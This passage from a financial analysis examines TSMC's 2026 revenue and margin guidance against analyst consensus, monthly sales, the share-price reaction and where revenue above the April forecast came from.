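Analysts' forecasts also varied, which a consensus figure doesn't show. Charles Shum of Bloomberg Intelligence had expected a first-quarter gross margin of about 65%, according to Webull, while KGI's *1Q26 preview* (2026) had forecast 65.9%. KGI therefore called the quarter "in line", although net profit was 6% above the consensus it used.

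### What counts as beating expectations

In April, even the bottom of TSMC's forecast range for second-quarter revenue was above the consensus, so the forecast beat expectations whichever part of the range was used for the comparison. By June the choice mattered, because the consensus had risen to $40.04 billion, according to MarketBeat's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Q2 2026 Earnings Report* (2026). All the percentages below are calculated.

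| TSMC's range | Compared with the April consensus ($38.1 billion) | Compared with the June consensus ($40.04 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom, $39.0 billion | 2.4% above | 2.6% below |
| Midpoint, $39.6 billion | 3.9% above | 1.1% below |
| Top, $40.2 billion | 5.5% above | 0.4% above |

By June, analysts expected second-quarter revenue above the midpoint of TSMC's forecast. Actual revenue was $40.2 billion, just enough to meet both the forecast and analysts' expectations.

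Comparing guidance with a consensus also mixes two kinds of forecast, because analysts try to predict the final result while TSMC's ranges tend to be cautious. KGI's preview forecast the two separately, predicting sequential revenue growth of 6.8% and guidance of mid- to high-single-digit growth. An investor who expected TSMC to reach the top of its range again would have seen the April forecast as 5.5% above the consensus, not 3.9%.

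Some analysts' estimates were much closer to TSMC's forecast than the average suggests. Morgan Stanley said the market expected growth of 5–10%, according to GMT8 Press' *Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs have successively raised the target price* (2026). That is $37.7–39.5 billion (calculated), so the midpoint of TSMC's forecast was almost exactly what the most optimistic investors already expected.

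### Analysts underestimated supply

The analysts whose second-quarter forecasts were too low seem to have been concerned about supply rather than demand for AI chips. JPMorgan expected growth of 6–8% and thought N3 capacity was the main limit. Before the call, UBS wrote that "supply constraints will limit meaningful upside for TSMC this year", as ZeroHedge reported. TSMC forecast 10% growth, which meant it expected to produce more with its factories, or to charge more, than these banks had assumed.

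JPMorgan's note describes how TSMC could produce some of the extra output. TSMC was using N7 factories to make the metal layers that connect the transistors on N3 wafers, and 28-nanometer factories to do the same for N5. This freed the newest factories for the steps that only they could do. JPMorgan expected N3 to run at over 120% of nominal capacity in 2026. It knew about these measures but still forecast less growth than TSMC did, so it probably underestimated how much they would add.

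The second-quarter results suggest that output mattered more than prices. According to Qasim and Tyagi, wafer shipments were 4.8% above Visible Alpha's consensus, while average wafer prices were below it.

KGI had more doubts about particular customers. It reported that Qualcomm had cut orders for phone chips because memory was expensive, and that Nvidia's demand for N3 had fallen 10% because of high-bandwidth memory supply problems. It also thought N2 was behind schedule because too many chips on each wafer were defective. But it expected Broadcom and MediaTek to take more N3 wafers, and Mark Li of Bernstein thought AI customers would quickly fill any capacity that others gave up.

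### Had analysts already expected growth above 30%?

At least one major bank already expected TSMC's 2026 revenue to grow by more than 30%. By 3 April, JPMorgan was forecasting 35% growth in US dollars, to about $165 billion (calculated). It thought TSMC might wait until July to raise its own forecast. TSMC raised it in April, but the new forecast of "above 30%" gave the bank no reason to change its number.

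The evidence for analysts as a group is weaker. AllMind's *TSM's AI Boom Continues* (2026) gives one consensus forecast from after the call of $160.67 billion in 2026 revenue, or 31.2% growth. Since analysts rarely cut their forecasts after good news, the average forecast in that group was probably no higher than 31% before the call, and some analysts in it may have expected less than 30%. The April raise seems to have confirmed the optimists' view and brought TSMC's guidance level with the other analysts' forecasts.

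The quarterly forecast gave analysts a better reason to raise their full-year figures than the full-year outlook of "above 30%" did. If second-quarter revenue had matched the consensus of $38.1 billion, 30% growth for the year would have required revenue to rise 7.6% in each of the last two quarters. At the midpoint of TSMC's forecast, the required rise was less than 4% a quarter. To reach JPMorgan's full-year forecast of 35%, it fell from about 12% a quarter to 9%. These growth rates are calculated, and the 12% assumes second-quarter revenue in the middle of the bank's own range.

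Commentators described the full-year change differently. Wu called it an upgrade that showed AI demand was resilient. Morningstar wrote in *TSMC earnings* (2026) that TSMC had "refined" its revenue and spending guidance to the upper bounds of the earlier ranges. The research firm kept its fair value estimate for the shares at NT$2,700, or $428 in New York, because the results changed little in its long-term view.

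"Refined" is accurate for capital spending, where the range stayed the same. It fits revenue less well, because "close to 30%" was not a range and had no upper bound. But Morningstar was right that the change was small for anyone valuing the company over many years. One extra percentage point of growth in 2026 is worth $1.2 billion of revenue (calculated), while investors valued TSMC at about $1.7 trillion. The same Morningstar note mistakenly gives first-quarter gross margin as 62.3%, the previous quarter's figure.

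Other analysts did change their valuations. KGI raised its target price from NT$2,420 to NT$2,600, mainly because of margins. It also raised its earnings-per-share forecasts by 6% for 2026 and 10% for 2027, citing cost reductions. Morgan Stanley raised its target to NT$2,588, and Goldman Sachs set its target at NT$2,750.

### The fall in the shares

TSMC's Taipei shares closed at a record NT$2,085 on 16 April, shortly before the results. The New York shares, the first to trade after the news, fell 3.1% that day, according to MEXC. The Taipei shares fell NT$55, or 2.6% (calculated), to NT$2,030 the next day (Chiang, *TSMC Drops 55 NTD, Taiwan Stocks Fall 327 Points*, 2026). They slipped again on Monday 20 April (Focus Taiwan, *Taiex's gains eroded as TSMC falls to negative territory*, 2026).

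Taiwan's other shares must have risen slightly overall on 17 April (calculated), so the general market did not cause TSMC's NT$55 fall in Taipei. On 15 April, a rise of about NT$25 in TSMC's shares had added around 200 points to the Taiex, Taiwan's main share index, according to Focus Taiwan. At that rate, the NT$55 fall would have subtracted about 440 points, but the Taiex lost only 328.

Barchart's *Profit Surged at TSMC. Why Is the Stock Still Falling After Earnings?* (2026) attributed the fall in the share price to cautious guidance, a high valuation and rising capital expenditure. Capital expenditure is the least convincing of these explanations, because moving from the middle of the budget range to the top adds $2 billion to spending, while a 2.6% fall took about $45 billion off TSMC's market value (calculated). Galen Zeng of the research firm IDC had told Reuters before the call that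 the spending plan would show how confident TSMC was about long-term AI demand, so a higher figure was arguably good news.

Barchart wrote that TSMC had maintained its full-year outlook rather than lifting it significantly. This is partly wrong, because TSMC did raise the outlook, though investors who shared JPMorgan's view may have hoped for a number closer to 35%.

TSMC's shares were highly valued, at about 26 times expected yearly earnings, and KGI had warned a week earlier that investors might be less tolerant of missed expectations. That could make the shares more sensitive to bad news, but TSMC had not missed expectations.

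Some reports pointed to the war in the Middle East, which Huang had warned could raise costs. Yet TSMC paired that warning with a forecast of slightly higher gross margin. Morningstar thought investors were too worried that Intel's packaging technology would win customers from TSMC, but that concern was not new on 16 April either.

The shares most likely fell because their price already reflected good results. Reuters put their gain for the year at 28% on 13 April and 35% on 16 April. Even after falling to NT$2,030, they were nearly 3% above the price implied by the earlier figure (calculated). Kerry Huang, an analyst at Concord Securities, said on 15 April that many investors expected good news from the call. ASML's shares also fell about 3% after good results that week, which suggests that expectations were high for chip companies generally. The rise before the fall supports profit-taking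 as an explanation, though profit-taking is easy to cite after any fall.

The fall in TSMC's shares was also small. According to Parameter, option prices had implied a move of about 5% in either direction after the results. Within two weeks the shares had recovered. They closed at NT$2,135 on 30 April, above their record from before the call, despite losing 2% that day (Bruyas, 2026, *Taiwan stocks fall 376 points amid market overheating fears*). The earlier fall is therefore weak evidence of how investors judged the guidance.

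### How estimates moved before July

The consensus forecast for second-quarter revenue rose by about 5%, from $38.1 billion in mid-April to $40.04 billion in June (the percentage is calculated, and the two figures come from different providers). It had moved past the midpoint of TSMC's range and almost to the top. April's sales alone did not justify this, since three months at April's level would have brought in only $38.9 billion at TSMC's assumed exchange rate (calculated). Analysts must have expected stronger sales in May and June, perhaps because of TSMC's record against its own guidance.

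Full-year estimates rose too. Just before the July results, Visible Alpha's consensus for 2026 revenue was about $164.8 billion, or growth of 35% (both calculated from the later revision), which matched JPMorgan's early April growth forecast. After TSMC raised its forecast to "slightly above 40%", the consensus rose 4.1% to $171.6 billion, or growth of 40.2% (calculated). Analysts' estimates had been well above TSMC's stated minimum before July, but afterwards they stayed very close to its new forecast.

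Analysts were much slower to raise their estimates of capital expenditure. Visible Alpha's consensus before the July results was $53.6 billion, slightly below the middle of TSMC's $52–56 billion range, although TSMC had been pointing to the high end since April. Some analysts may have doubted that TSMC could get enough equipment to spend more, or may not have updated their models. The midpoint of July's $60–64 billion budget was 16% above that consensus, but only 11% above the $56 billion that TSMC had indicated in April (both calculated).

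## How 2026 revenue and margins tracked the forecasts

TSMC's second-quarter revenue in 2026 was at the top of the April forecast, and its third-quarter revenue clearly beat the next one. By early December, the company was on course for full-year growth of about 44%. The monthly revenue reports gave early signs of this, but some were easy to misread.

### Monthly revenue from April to October

The figures through August come from TSMC's *2026 Monthly Revenue* (2026), September's from 黃's *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%* (2026), and October's from 황's *TSMC, 10월 매출 5869억 대만달러 '역대 최대'⋯전년比 59.7% 급증* (2026). The last column is calculated from the growth rates, except for the October 2025 figure, which TSMC (2025) published.

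| Month of 2026 | Revenue (NT$ billion) | Change from previous month | Growth on the year | Same month of 2025 (NT$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 410.7 | −1.1% | 17.5% | 350 |
| May | 417.0 | +1.5% | 30.1% | 321 |
| June | 442.7 | +6.2% | 67.9% | 264 |
| July | 467.6 | +5.6% | 44.7% | 323 |
| August | 514.8 | +10.1% | 53.3% | 336 |
| September | 511.9 | −0.6% | 54.6% | 331 |
| October | 586.9 | +14.7% | 59.7% | 367 |

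Revenue grew 17.5% year over year in April 2026, well below the 32% that TSMC's forecast implied for the quarter, and 67.9% in June, more than twice the implied rate. Monthly revenue rose only 8% between April and June. Year-over-year growth jumped because revenue had fallen by about a quarter between the same months of 2025, so June 2026 was compared with a much lower figure (both changes are calculated).

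Exchange rates caused part of that earlier fall. TSMC had assumed 32.5 New Taiwan dollars to the US dollar in April 2025 but only 29.0 in July, so by the end of that quarter each US dollar of sales was worth roughly 11% less in New Taiwan dollars. The rest was probably due to the timing of TSMC's shipments.

Applying April's growth rate to the whole quarter would have given revenue of $34.6 billion, more than $4 billion below the bottom of TSMC's range. June's rate would have given $49.5 billion. Both figures use TSMC's assumed exchange rate of NT$31.7 to the US dollar.

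Adding up the monthly figures works much better. May's revenue was a monthly record, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC posts record monthly sales of over NT$416.9 billion in May* (2026) noted that it put TSMC on track for a record quarter. June revenue between NT$409 billion and NT$447 billion would then have brought the quarter inside the forecast range (calculated). June's revenue was NT$442.7 billion, near the top of that band.

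TSMC published the June figure on 13 July, three days late, because an approaching typhoon had shut Taipei's financial markets. AsiaOne's *TSMC posts record revenue in second quarter on AI demand* (2026), a Reuters report, put the quarter's revenue at NT$1.27 trillion, slightly above the LSEG SmartEstimate of NT$1.264 trillion from 20 analysts.

The same method gave investors an early view of the third quarter. After TSMC reported its August revenue, it needed only NT$483 billion in September to reach the top of its forecast range (calculated), less than its August revenue. September revenue was NT$511.9 billion.

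### The second quarter

The table compares TSMC's forecasts with its results. It gave the third-quarter forecast in July and the fourth-quarter one in October.

| | Second quarter, forecast | Second quarter, result | Third quarter, forecast | Third quarter, result | Fourth quarter, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue ($ billion) | 39.0–40.2 | 40.20 | 44.6–45.8 | 46.72 | 52.3–54.3 |
| Gross margin | 65.5–67.5% | 67.7% | 65–67% | 66.4% | 65–67% |
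| Operating margin | 56.5–58.5% | 60.3% | 56–58% | 58.7% | 56.5–58.5% |
| New Taiwan dollars per US dollar | 31.7 | 31.6 (calculated) | 32.0 | 32.0 (calculated) | 31.8 |

Second-quarter revenue was 12.0% higher than in the first quarter. On TSMC's July call, Wendell Huang said that cost savings and fuller use of its factories had raised gross margin by more than overseas plants had lowered it. The exchange rate was almost exactly what TSMC had assumed, so currency did not lift results relative to the forecast.

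Operating margin was 2.8 points above the midpoint of its forecast. Higher gross margin accounts for 1.2 points of that, and lower operating expenses as a share of revenue account for the other 1.6. The April forecast implied a gap of 9.0 points between gross and operating margin, and the actual gap was 7.4 (all figures calculated). As in the three previous quarters, TSMC spent a smaller share of its revenue on research and administration than its forecast had allowed for.

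Li (2026), in *TSMC 2Q26 profit surges 77% to a record on AI demand*, reported that net profit rose 77% from a year earlier and that revenue, profit and earnings per share all beat expectations. The profit figure overstates the performance of TSMC's chip business because it includes gains of NT$63 billion on shares in Vanguard, a smaller Taiwanese foundry. TSMC made these gains by selling some of its stake and revaluing shares at the market price.

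The Vanguard gains contributed NT$2.24 of the quarter's NT$27.25 in earnings per share. Without them, profit would have grown by about 62% (calculated). LSEG's SmartEstimate just before the results was for 58.8% growth, so profit would still have exceeded it, but by about 2% instead of 11%. If analysts' estimates excluded the gains, the gains account for about four-fifths of the profit surprise.

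TSMC's third-quarter forecast was probably a bigger surprise than its second-quarter results. Just before the July call, Visible Alpha's consensus for full-year revenue implied about $89 billion for the second half, or an average of $44.4 billion a quarter (calculated). TSMC's forecast for the third quarter was above that average, at $45.2 billion at the midpoint, even though analysts presumably expected less revenue in the third quarter than in the fourth.

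### The third quarter

Revenue of $46.72 billion was 2.0% above the top of TSMC's guidance range and 3.4% above the midpoint (calculated). In each of the four previous quarters, revenue had been within 1% of the top of the range. Net profit was NT$763.06 billion, 2.2% above the LSEG consensus of 16 analysts, which *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026) reported as NT$746.3 billion.

Third-quarter profit grew only 8% from the second quarter, while revenue in New Taiwan dollars grew 17.6%, because the Vanguard gains had raised second-quarter profit. Without those gains, profit would have grown about 18% (calculated).

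Gross margin fell by 1.3 points to 66.4%, as TSMC had warned. N2 rose from 3% to 8% of wafer revenue in one quarter. TSMC had estimated in July that the steep N2 ramp would cost 3–4 points of margin, so other factors must have added about 2–3 points. A slightly weaker New Taiwan dollar accounts for roughly half a point (calculated), and the rest came from sources such as cost savings and higher output from existing factories.

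The gross margin forecast was also more accurate than usual. The result was 0.4 points above the midpoint, compared with 1.2 points in the second quarter and 2.2 in the first. TSMC may have forecast margins less cautiously, or lower margins on N2 may have offset its usual caution. Operating margin still finished above its forecast range, again mainly because operating expenses were lower than forecast.

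### Why growth was 41% in one currency and 51% in the other

Third-quarter revenue grew 41.2% from a year earlier in US dollars and 50.9% in New Taiwan dollars. The difference arose because a US dollar bought about 29.9 New Taiwan dollars in the third quarter of 2025 and 32.0 a year later, or 6.9% more. Multiplying the two effects gives the larger growth rate:

1.412 × 1.069 = 1.509

The exchange rate had the opposite effect at the start of the year. In the table, the exchange rates and the two growth rates for the fourth quarter of 2026 use the midpoint of TSMC's October forecast. Most of the other exchange rates are calculated from revenue in the two currencies.

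| Quarter | New Taiwan dollars per US dollar, 2025 | New Taiwan dollars per US dollar, 2026 | Growth in US dollars | Growth in New Taiwan dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 32.9 | 31.6 | 41% | 35% |
| Second | 31.1 | 31.6 | 34% | 36% |
| Third | 29.9 | 32.0 | 41% | 51% |
| Fourth (forecast) | 31.0 | 31.8 | 58% | 62% |

Revenue growth seems to accelerate sharply between the first quarter and the third in New Taiwan dollars, but it was almost the same in both quarters in US dollars. Business Standard's headline, *TSMC Q3 revenue surges 50% to $46.71 billion, beats market forecast* (2026), combined the growth rate in New Taiwan dollars with the revenue in US dollars, which did not grow by 50%.

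The weaker New Taiwan dollar also makes the improvement in margins look larger than it was. Third-quarter gross margin rose 6.9 points from 59.5% a year earlier. By the rule that each 1% change in the exchange rate moves gross margin by 0.4 points, currency accounts for about 2.8 of those points (calculated).

### The fourth-quarter forecast

In October TSMC forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $52.3–54.3 billion. The midpoint, $53.3 billion, is 14% above the third quarter and 58% above the fourth quarter of 2025. TSMC also widened its range for the first time in over a year, from $1.2 billion to $2.0 billion. Because revenue had grown, the new range was only as wide in percentage terms as the one for the third quarter of 2025, at 1.9% either side of the midpoint (calculated), so TSMC was not necessarily less certain.

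Analysts had expected revenue of $50.35 billion, according to 张. The bottom of TSMC's range was 3.9% above that, and the midpoint was 5.9% above (calculated). The midpoints of TSMC's margin ranges were below the consensus, at 66% against 66.1% for gross margin and 57.5% against 58% for operating margin, so the article's heading that the guidance beat expectations on every measure is wrong about margins.

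Huang expected N2 and the overseas factories to keep pulling the gross margin down in the fourth quarter. Because TSMC had grown larger and cut costs, he now expected the overseas factories to lower the margin by close to two percentage points for 2026 as a whole, the low end of the 2–3 points he had forecast in April.

The forecast reassured investors somewhat on a bad day for chip shares. TSMC's US shares fell nearly 3% in overnight trading, then recovered to a 0.6% loss as the details came out.

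October's revenue, the latest monthly figure available in early December, fits the forecast. 黃 (2026), in *台積電10月營收衝上5,868億元！再創單月歷史新高、年增近6成*, calculated that it made up about 34% of the revenue needed to reach the midpoint of the forecast range. To reach the top of the range, TSMC would need average monthly revenue of NT$570 billion in November and December, 3% less than in October.

In 2025, average monthly revenue in November and December was about 8% lower than in October. The same pattern in 2026 would give a quarter of about $52.5 billion, close to the bottom of the forecast range. If November and December instead matched October, the quarter would bring in $55.4 billion, well above the range (all calculated). October's record revenue therefore makes it likely that TSMC will meet its forecast, but is little help in predicting whether it will beat it. TSMC was due to publish November's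 revenue by about 10 December.

### From "above 30%" to about 44%

TSMC raised its full-year growth forecast three times in 2026, to "above 30%" in April, "slightly above 40%" in July and about 44% in October. The last two forecasts are close to what its quarterly figures implied.

The July forecast can be taken apart in the same way as the April one (all calculated):

- Revenue at exactly 40% growth: 122.4 × 1.40 = $171.4 billion
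- First half plus third-quarter midpoint: 35.9 + 40.2 + 45.2 = $121.3 billion
- Left for the fourth quarter: $50.1 billion

TSMC's July 2026 forecast implied that revenue would rise by at least 11% from the third quarter to the fourth. Its July 2025 forecast had implied a 10% fall, which was far too pessimistic. The 2026 forecast was much closer to what the company probably expected.

Analysts seem to have based their fourth-quarter estimates on TSMC's forecast of 40% growth for the full year. Their consensus of $50.35 billion in revenue was less than 1% above the $50.1 billion that this growth required. TSMC then forecast $53.3 billion, about $3 billion above both figures.

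By October most of the year was known, so its forecast is easy to check:

- First three quarters: 35.90 + 40.20 + 46.72 = $122.82 billion
- With the fourth-quarter midpoint: 122.82 + 53.3 = $176.1 billion
- Growth: 176.1 ÷ 122.4 − 1 = 43.9%

In the first nine months of 2026, TSMC earned slightly more than in all of 2025. The fourth-quarter forecast range implies full-year growth of 43.1–44.7%, so the full-year forecast of "about 44%" added no information. If fourth-quarter revenue beats the midpoint of the range by 2–3%, as it usually has, full-year growth will be about 45% (calculated).

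The increase from 40% to 44% is worth about $4.8 billion. Third-quarter revenue above the midpoint accounts for $1.5 billion of this, and the higher fourth-quarter forecast accounts for about $3.2 billion (calculated).

### Where the extra $17 billion came from

In April, TSMC set a minimum of 30% growth for the year, which would have meant revenue of $159.1 billion. Revenue is on course to be about $17 billion higher. The table shows when the gap opened by comparing actual revenue with the steadiest path to 30% growth, in which revenue matched the midpoint of the second-quarter forecast and then grew by 3.7% a quarter. The figures for this path are calculated, as TSMC never published one.

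| Quarter of 2026 | Path to 30% growth ($ billion) | Result or forecast ($ billion) | Difference ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 35.90 | 35.90 | 0 |
| Second | 39.60 | 40.20 | 0.60 |
| Third | 41.06 | 46.72 | 5.66 |
| Fourth | 42.56 | 53.30 (forecast midpoint) | 10.74 |
| Year | 159.12 | 176.12 | 17.00 |

Only $0.6 billion of the gap came from the quarter that TSMC had forecast directly in April. The other $16.4 billion is in the second half, for which the company had given only a full-year minimum. Almost two-thirds of the gap is in the fourth quarter and is still a forecast.

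HPC accounted for roughly nine-tenths of TSMC's revenue growth between the first quarter and the third. HPC revenue rose from about $21.9 billion to $31.8 billion (calculated from rounded shares), while TSMC's total rose from $35.9 billion to $46.7 billion. Smartphone revenue rose by only about half a billion dollars, even though TSMC makes many of the chips for new phones in the third quarter.

The shares of wafer revenue show which nodes the growth came from. The last column is a rough calculation that assumes wafers made up the same share of total revenue in both quarters.

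| Node | Share of wafer revenue, first quarter | Share of wafer revenue, third quarter | Share of the growth between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | Too small to show | 8% | 35% |
| N3 | 25% | 33% | 60% |
| N5 | 36% | 28% | 1% |
| N7 | 13% | 10% | 0% |
| Older nodes | 26% | 21% | 4% |

N2 got most of the attention in TSMC's forecasts, but N3 contributed more of the growth.

### What caused the gap

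TSMC attributed its results to strong demand for its newest nodes. But customers already wanted more chips in April than TSMC could make, so demand alone cannot explain why revenue was so much higher than the minimum TSMC forecast that month. TSMC must have made more chips than that minimum required, charged more for them, or set the minimum well below the revenue it expected.

The N2 ramp accounts for about a third of the growth up to the third quarter. It accounts for less of the gap between the results and the April forecast, because TSMC had been planning the ramp for years and must have included some N2 revenue in that forecast. N2 added to the gap only if it grew faster than planned.

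TSMC's margin forecasts suggest that N2 production did not grow much faster than planned. Huang's July estimate of how much N2 would reduce second-half gross margin works out to about 1.7–2.3 points over the full year (calculated), slightly below the 2–3 points he had forecast in April. A much larger ramp than planned would normally have raised that estimate. This evidence is indirect, because the estimate could also have fallen if N2 became more profitable or sales of other chips rose.

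**Extra output from existing factories** probably matters more, because N3 brought in the most new revenue before any of the new N3 factories opened. TSMC's inventory fell from 87 to 82 days in the third quarter, which Huang linked to higher wafer shipments. This confirms that volumes rose, although some of those wafers entered production in the second quarter, when inventory was building.

In April, TSMC had already described its measures for raising output, but the published figures do not show how much it expected them to add. It is therefore unclear how far TSMC exceeded its plan.

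**Prices** are harder to assess, because C.C. Wei's comments don't rule out small increases. When Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan asked in July whether TSMC would charge more for the value it provides, Wei said that customers could not survive sudden large increases and that he did not want to "squeeze them out from the market". He joked that he envied a memory maker's 86% gross margin and would be happy with 68%, almost exactly what TSMC had just reported. In October, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*, he said that prices were flexible and depended on where TSMC made a chip and which technology it used.

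Gross margin gives a rough idea of how much prices could explain. It was 66.4% in the third quarter. Subtracting half a point for the weaker New Taiwan dollar since the first quarter, and adding back the 3–4 points that N2 took off the margin, gives 68.9–69.9%, about 3–4 points above the first quarter. If the cost per wafer had stayed the same, prices would have had to rise 9–12% to lift the margin that far.

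Revenue from all nodes except N2 grew by about 20% over the same period (all calculated). Price increases could therefore account for around half of that growth only if cost savings and fuller factories added nothing to the margin. Huang cited both as reasons for the higher second-quarter margin, so price increases probably accounted for well under half of the growth, unless rising material costs offset some of their effect on the margin.

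A rise in average revenue per wafer would not show that TSMC had raised prices. An N3 wafer sells for more than an N5 wafer, so the average rises when TSMC converts machines from N5 to N3, even if both prices stay the same.

**Cautious forecasting** must account for part of the gap, since "above 30%" was a minimum. In early April, JPMorgan already expected growth of 35%, or about $6 billion more revenue than the minimum (calculated). TSMC knew its own production plans and order book better than JPMorgan did, so in April it could probably have forecast at least $6 billion of the $17 billion gap.

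It is less clear whether TSMC expected the other $11 billion. Few outsiders seem to have foreseen it, as the consensus was still about 35% just before the July results. TSMC may have expected much of it, because it must have known in April roughly how much capacity it would have by the autumn. But its July decision to raise the capital budget by at least $4 billion suggests that demand had also grown beyond its plans, and customers who are short of chips may accept higher prices or help TSMC rearrange production. The published results can show when the extra revenue arrived and which products and nodes it came from, but showing how much of it TSMC expected would require a quarterly breakdown of its internal April forecast.
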